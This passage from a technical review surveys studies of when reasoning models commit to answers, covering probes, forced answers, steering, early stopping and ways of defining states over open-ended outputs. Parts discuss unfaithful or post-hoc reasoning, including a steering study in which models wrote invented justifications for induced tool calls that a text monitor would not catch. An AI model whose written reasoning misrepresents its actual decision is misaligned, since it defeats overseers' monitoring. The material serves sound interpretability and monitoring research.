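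The rate also depends on the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. Without them, the monitor could probably have named the right letter for many MMLU questions before reading any reasoning. The high rates on MMLU therefore show that a preference appeared late in the text, but not that the answer was unpredictable to an outside reader.

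### Backtracking and early stopping

If a model's answer is settled from the start, a written "wait" or "let me reconsider" may be for show. The researchers used the monitor to label steps in which a model corrected itself, reconsidered or had a sudden insight. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. These traces contained 0.020 such steps per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

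According to the abstract, these steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The rate is about half as high in the confident traces, which is too small a difference to support that claim but suggests that backtracking is partly a sign of real uncertainty.

The timing was less consistent. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but not on GPQA. In GPT-OSS-120B, the written change tended to come before the shift. The results also depended on the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count. Backtracking therefore gives some information about a trace as a whole, but it is a poor indicator of when the answer changed.

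The probe can also be used to stop the model early. According to the abstract, this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. For R1, the main text reports that stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. In these tests the final answer came from the probe, not the model, which works only because the questions have four known options.

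### Locating the commitment point

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the commitment point in individual traces, including mathematics and logic problems without answer options. They cut each trace after every sentence i, forced an answer and recorded p_i, the model's confidence in its most likely answer. They then looked for the sentence with the largest jump in confidence:

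Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1),  i* = argmax_i Δ_i.

In gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS-120B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as big as the second largest. After that jump, forced answers almost always matched the final answer, so i* usually coincides with the commitment point.

The largest jump in confidence can come before the forced answer settles, because p_i may be confidence in a wrong answer. In the four-sentence trace where the model first reaches 16:45 and then corrects itself, suppose its confidence is 0.30 before any reasoning and 0.35, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.95 after the four sentences. The largest jump comes at the second sentence, where the model reaches 16:45, but the forced answer settles on 16:25 only later. Scalena and colleagues call such confident wrong answers "mid-guesses". They were common before the boundary and rare after it, so the formula seems to have been wrong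 in this way only occasionally.

Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. Across the same four sets of problems, it came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. This complicates the account in *Reasoning Theater*, where question difficulty matters most. The two studies also cover different cases, because Scalena and colleagues discarded traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. One would expect the most performative text in those traces.

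To test whether the text after the boundary matters, researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed 50%, 27% of the answers stayed the same for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

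This comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers changed text before the boundary, they also removed all later text, which might have contained a correction, but when they changed text after it, the model still had the intact earlier text. Even so, heavy changes to the later text altered 28% of the answers, which fits poorly with the paper's description of that text as epiphenomenal (having no effect on the answer).

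This method also requires the finished trace. It identifies when the forced answer stopped changing in that trace, but not whether it could still have changed. If 20 of 100 continuations from the same sentence ended in a different answer, those traces would have later commitment points. Sampling continuations from the commitment point would show how firm the commitment was, but Scalena and colleagues leave this to future work.

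### How well a probe finds the commitment point

Forcing an answer after every sentence is too expensive for routine use, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to classify each sentence as no guess, mid-guess or final guess. The results on MATH-500, which also supplied the training traces, were as follows:

| Model | Signalled too early | Signalled at the exact sentence | Never signalled | Median delay, as a share of the trace | Tokens saved |
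|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 27% | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| gemma-4-26B | 16% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 0% | 19% | 48% |

The probes were better at recognising that a model had settled on an answer than at finding the sentence where it settled. They also worked on problem sets they hadn't been trained on, though they signalled too early in up to 21% of the traces from those sets.

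For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first "final guess" kept 89% of the full accuracy and saved 39% of tokens. Stopping only after five in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. On the logic puzzles, the probe saved only 6% of tokens, and accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%.

### Answers decoded before any reasoning

Some probes predict a model's answer before it has written a word. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five non-reasoning models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on yes-or-no questions. They took activations at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the average before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers. They scored new activations by how closely each pointed in the resulting direction.

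In separate tests, they took correct answers and replaced the model's reasoning with three dots or with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models:

| Questions | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms in a sentence | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
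| Plausible sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. But a model may not need its written reasoning even when a probe performs poorly. For one Qwen model, the probe's AUROC on logical deduction was only 0.69, yet replacing the reasoning with dots changed none of the sampled answers.

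A model can still change an answer that a probe predicts accurately. Probes predicted answers about anachronisms almost perfectly, but misleading reasoning overturned more than half of them in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can override them.

A decision to act may also be predictable in advance. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's choice between calling an external tool, such as a search function, and responding without one. They used two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. A linear probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The AUROC fell early in the reasoning and came close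 to 1 by the end. The probes' predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

Much of this decision may be obvious from the prompt. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools, and the BFCL test combines a set of requests that the tools fit with a set that they don't. A classifier trained on the prompt's text might therefore do nearly as well, but the main results don't include one.

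### Changing an early decision

To test whether the activations behind these predictions influence the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models towards or away from tool calls. Their vector was the average activation before tool calls minus the average before other responses. At the strongest settings, each tested on 100 examples, the decision changed this often:

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
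|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance.

The written reasoning often justified the decision that steering produced. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts or intentions. A text monitor would see the model's justification but not the steering that caused the action.

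But these experiments don't isolate the effect of the early decision, because the researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned. On When2Call without reasoning, steering removed only 18% of tool calls and turned 29% of the other responses into tool calls. If the early decision alone determined the action, reasoning shouldn't make the action easier to change. The vector probably worked partly by changing the reasoning, though the researchers also added it at more tokens when the model reasoned.

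Cox and colleagues also steered at every token after the prompt. For every combination of model and task, their vector changed more answers than random vectors of the same length did. But the random vectors changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing. Steering often damaged the reasoning in general. In a sample of 200 wrong answers it produced, a judge model rated 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

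On GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model tested, steering had almost no effect beyond that of random vectors, even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. Together with the results on tool calls, this means that a reasoning model's early decision is easier to reverse in some cases than in others.

### Which sub-answers form early in arithmetic

Arithmetic problems make it possible to track every intermediate result. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, used problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2, A=?". They trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token and layer, then recorded the best accuracy before and during the written reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results on problems of this form were:

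| Variable | Calculations needed | Best accuracy before the reasoning | Best accuracy during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 49.0% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 25.1% | 100% |

The model computed single-step results before it wrote anything, including some that the problem didn't require, but it completed the longer calculations only as it wrote. Eight other models showed a similar pattern on problems with two calculations. In the train problem, we might expect a model to convert the 95 minutes before writing and to find the arrival time only while writing, although these tests used only single-digit numbers.

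Kudo and colleagues then ran Qwen2.5-7B on a version of a problem with a different value for B, and copied some activations from B's equation into the original run. When the model reasoned freely, its final answer matched the copied value in all 2,000 tests. When they made it continue from the original written steps, it followed those steps every time. The researchers conclude that the early result affects the final answer through the text the model writes.

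Unlike the steering studies, this experiment changed only the prompt's activations. But the copied activations came from the altered number and the token after it, so copying them may have changed the model's representation of the problem, not just an early result. The second test also favoured the text, because the written steps restated the original equation. None of the nine models was trained to reason at length.

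### Whether later steps matter less

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much an answer depends on each step. They put an error into step k, deleted all later steps and compared the model's confidence in the right answer with its confidence after the intact chain. Their measure is

NLDD = 100 × (L_clean − L_corrupt) / |L_clean|,

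where L is the right answer's lead over the best alternative in the model's token scores, rescaled so that models are comparable. If the error reduces the lead from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. If the lead grows from 4 to 6, it is −50.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on school mathematics, logic and bracket matching, with 100 examples per task. Errors had the most effect when they came 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, for example at step 5 of 6 on GSM8K. They call this point the reasoning horizon and report that later steps had little or negative effect.

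A peak will always appear somewhere, so it isn't evidence that models stop using their reasoning. In such short chains, it may simply mark the step that computes the answer before a last step repeats it. The method also combines two effects, because it deletes most of the chain when the error is near the start.

On the logic questions, the average NLDD was 84.3 for a Llama model and −52.5 for a Gemma model. The negative score means that errors in the Gemma model's reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. It answered 99% of these questions correctly, so it was probably not getting its answers from the written steps.

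### Commitment, guess or easy question

When a probe finds an answer early, the model may already be committed to it, meaning that nothing the model would normally write will change the answer. The answer may also be a guess that the model goes on to check. Or the question may be so easy that the model would reach the same answer however it reasoned, in which case the early prediction is weak evidence about the role of the reasoning.

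Researchers could test whether a model has committed to an early answer or is only guessing by making that answer wrong on a problem the model can normally solve. They would change only the activations at the prompt, use a probe to confirm that the early answer had changed, and sample many continuations. A committed model would keep the wrong answer, while one that had only been guessing would usually return to the right one. They would also need to test whether the model does as well without reasoning, to identify easy questions.

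None of these studies does all of this. The steering studies keep intervening while the model reasons, and the arithmetic study may have changed the problem along with the early result. Cox and colleagues' tests show that misleading reasoning can override an early answer, but a model might never write such reasoning on its own.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) examined a wrong answer that arises naturally. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and long reasoning hardly helped. Jo then used an oracle trained by Karvonen and colleagues to interpret the model's activations. Just before the answer, the oracle's output was "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk" and in 5 of 6 that ended in "drive". The result for the "drive" runs would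 be consistent with a default answer of "walk" that reasoning sometimes overrides.

But even when the oracle received the activations of the answer itself, it identified "drive" in only three of those six runs, so it may have tended to output "walk" for this question regardless of the model's answer. Its results also depended on how the oracle's prompt was worded. In the runs that ended in "walk", it identified the written answer in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model would give. Jo calls the results preliminary.

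When a large model has an answer early on a recall question, the simplest explanation is that the question is easy. When a problem requires several dependent steps, the evidence mostly suggests that early answers are guesses or partial results, which the model revises or completes as it writes. The mid-guesses in Scalena and colleagues' traces are the most direct example, because the model gave these wrong answers an average confidence of 0.69 and later abandoned them. Zhou and colleagues' inserted errors also fit this account, since they changed most forced answers but hardly any final ones.

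Nearly all the evidence that a model can have an answer before it reasons comes from questions with two or four possible answers. The prompt usually lists the options, so a model can favour one before it has worked anything out, and a probe only has to distinguish a few categories. Scalena and colleagues' mathematics and logic problems have open answers, but a program can check whether two answers are equivalent. For an essay or a research plan, researchers would have to decide which outputs count as the same answer before they could say when the model had settled on one.

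## How can a state space be defined over open-ended outputs?

For a question with four answer options, four probabilities can describe how likely each answer is after a given prefix. Essays, proofs and programs have no complete list of possible outcomes. If a model writes ten essays from the same prefix, no two will be identical, so counting identical outputs will give each essay a probability of 0.1 no matter how similar their arguments are. Without a list of outcomes, it is unclear what should make up the state space, the set of states that a model can be in.

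### Distances to the answer options

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, draw maps of how models reason on multiple-choice questions. They place each prefix s_i by its distance d to each of the k options c_1 … c_k:

f_i = [d(s_i, c_1), …, d(s_i, c_k)],  d(s_i, c_j) = p(c_j | s_i)^(−1/|c_j|).

Here p(c_j | s_i) is the probability that the model would write option c_j directly after the prefix, and |c_j| is the option's length in tokens. The distance is the option's perplexity, so likely options are close. The researchers then divide the vector by its sum.

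Suppose the train problem offers four options, each one token long, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. The distances are 2, 4, 10 and 20, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.06, 0.11, 0.28 and 0.56. A standard program then places such vectors on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones as close together as possible. The researchers always list the correct option first, so that traces from different questions fit on one map.

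On 50 algebra questions, traces from more accurate models moved towards the correct option sooner. Wrong traces also tended to settle near a wrong option earlier than correct traces settled near the correct one. With one prompting method, for example, wrong traces had settled 20% to 40% of the way through, while correct traces settled only in the last fifth.

The paper's measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the normalised distances, is less trustworthy because it can be higher when the model is confident than when it is undecided. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the measure is 1.61 bits, although the entropy of the probabilities is 0.24 bits. If it gives one option 0.0001 and splits the rest evenly between the other three, the entropy of the probabilities is 1.59 bits, but the measure is only 0.01 bits because one huge distance makes up nearly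 the whole sum.

The method needs a list of options because each number in f_i is the distance to one of them. A researcher could replace the options with ten sampled essays, but the distance to an essay would depend mostly on its wording. A prefix that leads to the same argument as one of the essays, but in different words, could be far from all ten.

### Grouping outputs by meaning

Another approach is to sample complete outputs, use a program to group those that mean the same thing, and treat each group as one outcome. The usual test is mutual entailment, which means that each text must be true whenever the other is. "A corroded bolt broke" and "A bolt broke that had corroded" pass this test. "A corroded bolt broke because nobody had inspected it" entails both, but neither entails it, so it counts as a different explanation.

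Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, is the entropy of these groups:

H_sem = −Σ_k P(C_k) log₂ P(C_k),

where P(C_k) is the total probability of the outputs in group C_k. The simplest estimate of P(C_k) is the share of samples that fall into the group.

Suppose a model writes ten explanations of a bridge failure. Six blame a corroded bolt, three blame missed inspections that let the bolt corrode, and one blames an overloaded truck. Treating these as three groups gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an entropy of 1.30 bits. An engineer who only wants to know which part failed could merge the first two groups, which would give shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.47 bits. A court deciding who is liable would keep those groups separate. Both entropies are correct for the same ten texts because they are based on different groupings.

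Groups can serve as a state space only if they are the same at every prefix. One way to ensure this is to pool the continuations from all prefixes, group them once, and then compute each prefix's outcome distribution over the groups. The distribution for the bridge explanation might start at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and move to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) after the model writes about the inspection records. If a researcher grouped each prefix's continuations separately, the first group at one step might be unrelated to the first group at the next.

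*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a "meaning space" by whichever relation the researcher uses to compare texts. In the paper's example, a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, so the semantic entropy was low, but the hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. This is only one case, but it shows how two prefixes could share a state in meaning space while their activations differ in an important way.

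### When similarity is not transitive

Groups make sense only if sameness is transitive, which means that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Logical entailment has this property, but a program's similarity scores need not. Take three explanations of the bridge failure:

- A: Corrosion broke the bolt.
- B: Corrosion and overloading together broke the bolt.
- C: Overloading broke the bolt.

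Suppose a program treats two texts as the same if their similarity is above 0.7, and that texts A and B have a similarity of 0.8, B and C 0.8, and A and C 0.4. If the program starts with A and adds every text similar to A, the groups are {A, B} and {C}. If it starts with C, they are {B, C} and {A}. If it starts with B, all three texts are in one group. The semantic entropy is 0.92 bits in the first two cases and 0 in the third, so the entropy depends on the order in which the program reads the texts.

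Another approach skips the groups and uses the similarities directly. A simple version puts all pairwise similarities into a matrix, divides it by the number of texts, and computes the entropy of the eigenvalues, which then add up to one. The result is 0 if all texts are identical. If they have nothing in common, it equals the entropy with each text in its own group. For the three explanations, it is 0.84 bits regardless of their order.

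This gives a stable measure of spread but no list of states. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score from a method of this kind can show that the answers are diverse without showing which groups exist or which answer is typical of each. A researcher who wants to know whether the model is heading for "corrosion" or "overloading" still has to decide which answers count as each.

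### Errors in judging sameness

The boundary is only as good as the program that compares the texts. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, separate two parts of these methods. An operator compares two answers, and an aggregator turns all the comparisons into one score. They argue that researchers have mostly worked on the aggregator, while the operator causes more of the errors. To test common operators, they built sets of 1,000 answer pairs:

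| Operator | Pairs compared | Same answer? | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | A right answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 |
| The language model's hidden states | Contradictory answers with the same ending | No | 0.87 |
| Entailment model | Two right answers of very different length | Yes | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | A full sentence and the bare name that answers the question | Yes | 0.27 |

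A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector and compares the vectors, so it treats "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" as nearly the same. An entailment model makes the opposite mistake, treating "It is Paris" and a longer sentence that gives the same answer as different. These averages show that the two types of operator tend to err in opposite directions, but they are not error rates, which also depend on the threshold and on how the program scores other pairs.

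Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement encoder on answers to factual questions. For each question, a judge model sorted Llama-3.1-8B's answers into right and wrong. The encoder takes each answer and its question as input, and learns to place two right answers close together and a wrong one further away. Using it in existing methods improved performance in 120 of 126 tests. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

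The training relies on the assumption that all correct answers to a question have the same meaning. This is reasonable for a question like "What is the capital of France?" but not for an essay or a research plan, because two good essays on the same question may reach opposite conclusions. The better results therefore don't show that such an encoder could define states for open-ended tasks.

Raveendran and colleagues explain that the entropy underestimates the uncertainty if a program merges answers with different meanings, and overestimates it if the program splits paraphrases into separate groups. For the court in the bridge example, merging the first two groups would lower the entropy from 1.30 to 0.47 bits even though the model's explanations differed about the inspections.

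Their own method groups sentence-encoder vectors and rejects any grouping that contains a group with too much spread. They set the spread limit separately for each model and dataset, choosing the value that gave the highest AUROC. The limits tended to be stricter for Falcon-7B-Instruct than for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, so two answers could count as the same when one model wrote them and as different when the other did. This is acceptable for predicting errors, but the groups don't define meaning independently of the model.

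### Turning steps into labels

One can also label each step by what the model is doing, instead of grouping the final outputs. Any text can then be represented as a sequence drawn from a small set of labels, even if its outcome is hard to classify. *PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) cuts traces at blank lines and has a language model assign each step one of four labels: setup, computation, checking or final answer. "Checking" covers tests of earlier results and expressions of doubt. Any step that states a conclusion counts as "final answer", so the label can occur many times in one trace.

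They then counted how often each label followed each other label:

P(next label is c′ | current label is c) = (number of moves from c to c′) / (number of moves from c).

The averages over four reasoning models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights and four sets of mathematics, science and general questions were:

| Current step | Next: final answer | Next: setup | Next: computation | Next: checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
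| Final answer | 0.466 | 0.076 | 0.131 | 0.326 |
| Setup | 0.038 | 0.419 | 0.445 | 0.098 |
| Computation | 0.060 | 0.079 | 0.715 | 0.147 |
| Checking | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.320 | 0.438 |

This table is called a transition matrix. It shows, for example, that about a third of the steps right after a stated answer were checking steps.

Chang and colleagues compared the matrices of right and wrong traces and concluded that wrong traces get trapped in loops of checking, but the difference is smaller than this suggests. In wrong traces, 46.6% of checking steps were followed by another checking step, compared with 42.1% in right traces. If these probabilities applied at every step, a stretch of checking would last 1.87 steps on average in wrong traces and 1.73 in right ones. Wrong traces probably also come from harder problems, which may call for more checking.

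Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, let a program find the states instead of choosing labels in advance. They put the vectors of a step's tokens into a matrix X_t, added XᵀX to a running total for the trace, and described the step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of that total:

G_t = G_(t−1) + X_tᵀX_t.

A clustering program then sorted the steps into five states, and the researchers named each state after reading the steps in it. They report a typical path from describing the scenario to evaluating the options and forming an answer.

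There is reason to doubt that these states represent kinds of reasoning. Adding XᵀX to the total can never lower any of its eigenvalues, so each of the 64 numbers stays the same or grows with every step. Clustering would therefore separate early, middle and late steps even if the model did the same thing at every step. The states' names also fit poorly with the order in which they appear. In Llama's answers to questions about social situations, "scenario description" came fourth of the five states on average, after "answer synthesis".

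### Is the previous label enough?

A transition matrix uses only the current label to predict the next one. For this to work, all prefixes with the same label must have the same probabilities for what follows. The exact state has this property by definition, but labels may not.

Chang and colleagues tested this by also fitting chains that use the last two labels or more. A chain that uses one label has 12 free probabilities, three for each of the four labels. With two labels it has 48, and the extra freedom always makes it fit the recorded traces at least as well. They therefore compared the chains by the Bayesian information criterion,

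BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of free probabilities, n is the number of observations and L is the probability that the fitted chain gives to the data. A lower value is better. The chain with two labels had the lowest value, except for one model on the AIME problems. One previous label is therefore not enough.

The checking label shows what goes wrong:

| Last two steps | Next: final answer | Next: computation | Next: checking |
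|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer, then checking | 0.506 | 0.178 | 0.249 |
| Computation, then checking | 0.056 | 0.390 | 0.451 |

A model usually restates an answer right after checking it, but rarely states one right after checking a calculation. The simple matrix gives a probability of 0.124 in both cases, which is wrong for both. The values for the first row varied a lot between models and datasets, but the gap between the two cases is too large to ignore.

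Using two labels doesn't solve the general problem. Suppose two traces on the train problem have both reached a final answer and begun to check it, but one has the correct answer, 16:25, and the other has 16:45. Their last two labels are the same. The first will very likely end in the right answer, while the second will do so only if the check finds the error. Adding a third or fourth label wouldn't separate them if both had gone through the same kinds of steps, because the traces differ in the content of the steps, which the labels leave out.

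### Testing a chain before using it

The chains can answer practical questions if they fit. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* applies them to agents, whose steps include tool calls and retries as well as reasoning. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), each run ends in one of two further states, success or failure, which it can't leave. If Q contains the probabilities of moving between the ordinary states and R contains each state's probability of moving directly to success, the probabilities of eventual success are

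V = (I − Q)⁻¹ R,

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose an agent that is working keeps working with probability 0.6, starts checking with 0.3 and fails with 0.1. From checking, it returns to work with probability 0.4, continues checking with 0.1 and succeeds with 0.5. The formula gives a probability of eventual success of 0.63 from work and 0.83 from checking. These are continuation values, and they require no new rollouts.

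However, the chain gives every checking step the same value of 0.83. If 80% of checks concern correct work and succeed 95% of the time, while the other 20% concern faulty work and succeed 35% of the time, the average is 0.83. The chain's value would be correct on average but far too high for the runs with faulty work, which most need attention.

The paper proposes two tests that a chain has to pass before anyone relies on it. The first compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number the chain predicts. The second applies a criterion similar to BIC to compare chains that use one previous state with chains that use two. On 15 artificial datasets in which two previous states mattered, the first test rejected none of the chains and the second rejected all of them. Two processes can succeed in the same number of steps while going through their states in different orders,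 so a chain that predicts the length of runs correctly may still have the wrong states.

On 30 artificial datasets in which one previous state was enough to predict the next, the two tests together accepted every chain. They also accepted chains for seven agent designs, but the traces in that test were generated from the fitted chains themselves, so they had to fit. In another test, the researchers fitted the chains on half of the traces and predicted the success rate in the other half after any number of steps, with an error of at most 0.053. These traces were also controlled, and the researchers left raw traces from two agent benchmarks to future work. The results show that the tests can detect a bad chain, but they don't show that one previous state is enough for real agents.

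### A state that predicts every future

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, provides a definition that avoids these problems. Two histories h and h′ are in the same state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

h ~ h′ if and only if P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for all futures.

The resulting groups are called causal states, although the definition involves only prediction and not cause and effect. Equality is transitive, so the groups don't depend on the order of comparison. One previous state is also always enough. If h and h′ have the same probabilities for all futures, and the same symbol x comes next, then

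P(future | h, x) = P(x, then future | h) / P(x | h)

is the same for h′, because both terms on the right are. The two histories therefore stay together after every possible next symbol.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, work with a closely related idea. They assume that a hidden process with a few states produces the data. An observer who knows how the process works but can't see its current state can still assign a probability to each state, and these probabilities form the observer's belief state η. After seeing a symbol x, the observer updates it by

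η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1),

where T^(x) contains the probabilities of producing x and moving from one hidden state to another. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. At first, each of the three positions has a probability of 1/3. If the observer sees a 1, it can't be the fixed 0. The fixed 1 was certain to produce it, while the random digit had only a 50% chance, so the fixed 1 is now twice as likely, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Two digits are enough to show why the next symbol alone can't define a state:

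| Digits seen | What comes next | Next digit is 0 | Digit after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Certainly the random digit | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both histories give the same probabilities for the next digit but different ones for the digit after it, so they are different states.

### Belief states in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues then tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol represents belief states. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. Each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. These points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

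The researchers trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of its last-layer activation to the three belief probabilities. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. The fractal also appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and applied it to the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fit depends on a real correspondence between activations and beliefs.

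For Mess3, the beliefs are closely related to the probabilities of the next letter, so the activations might represent only those probabilities. A second process repeatedly generates two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next bit, which makes it possible to distinguish the two explanations. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the corresponding distances between the transformer's activations, while distances between next-bit probabilities explained 31%.

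In this case, the transformer's last layer didn't contain the full pattern. The researchers found it only when they combined the activations of all layers. The last layer has to produce the next symbol's probabilities, so it can drop distinctions that matter only later. For the same reason, a probe that reads only the last layer of a language model may miss information about later text.

### Several agents at once

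Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended this work to sequences produced by two interacting agents. Each agent is a small random process that responds to the other's last action. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the agents' starting states are independent, an observer can keep a separate belief about each agent's internal state instead of one combined belief over every pair of states. With three internal states for each agent and three possible actions, the separate beliefs need 10 numbers and the combined belief needs 26.

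A transformer trained on such sequences represented the two beliefs in separate parts of its activations. Linear maps recovered each belief, explaining at least 99.2% of the variance on new data. Replacing the activations for one agent's belief with those from a different sequence closed about 98% of the gap between the transformer's original predictions and the correct predictions for the replacement belief. The transformer therefore used these representations, which the earlier study's linear maps couldn't show. Some other processes were hard to change in this way.

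They also report that if one merges some of the agents' actions into broader categories, the separate beliefs may no longer be enough, and predicting the simplified sequence can take more numbers than predicting the original. Replacing the steps of a trace with a few labels is a similar simplification. It shortens the description of the past but may remove the details that made the future easy to predict.

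### Why the definition does not carry over directly

In these experiments, the researchers designed the process that produced the data, so they could calculate every belief state and look for it in the activations. Nobody knows the process behind human writing or has a list of its hidden states. The Mess3 result makes it plausible that language models also represent information about the distant future, but it doesn't provide a state space for their reasoning.

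Applying the definition of causal states to a language model's own output doesn't help either. The futures are all possible token sequences that could follow a prefix, and even a small difference in the prefix's wording changes their probabilities slightly. Almost every prefix is therefore its own state, so using causal states barely simplifies the exact state.

Merging prefixes whose probabilities differ slightly would again cause a problem with transitivity. For example, if the largest allowed difference were 0.05, a prefix with a probability of 0.50 for some outcome would match one with 0.54, which would match one with 0.58, but the first and third wouldn't match.

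Another option is to count only the final answer as the future. Two prefixes then share a state if they have the same distribution over final answers, and differences in wording no longer matter. But prefixes that share a state can still develop differently. Suppose two prefixes both have a 50% chance of ending at 16:25 and a 50% chance of ending at 16:45. In one, the model is about to convert the 95 minutes, and that step will decide the answer. In the other, it is about to restate the question, which will leave the chances at 50/50.

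| | Chance of 16:25 now | Chance of 16:25 after one more step |
|---|---|---|
| About to convert the minutes | 0.5 | 1 or 0, equally likely |
| About to restate the question | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average after the next step is 0.5 in both cases, as it must be for a continuation value. But someone deciding whether to wait one more step before interrupting the model needs to distinguish the two cases. The outcome distribution gives the probability of each final answer, but it doesn't determine how that distribution is likely to change at the next step. One could split the states further, until all prefixes in a state also have the same chances of moving to each of the other states. For a language model, the splitting might continue until nearly every prefix was again in its own state.

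### Choosing the outcome

There is therefore no single state space for open-ended reasoning. Once researchers choose what a state has to predict, that choice determines which prefixes share a state:

| What the state has to predict | Two prefixes share a state if they have the same | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every future token | Probability for every continuation | Almost every prefix is its own state |
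| One of the listed options | Probabilities for the options | Open-ended tasks have no list |
| The meaning of the final output | Probabilities for groups of outputs | The groups depend on how one judges sameness |
| The result of an automatic check | Probability of each result | Anything the check doesn't test is invisible |
| The kind of step that comes next | Probabilities for the next label | Right and wrong content can get the same label |

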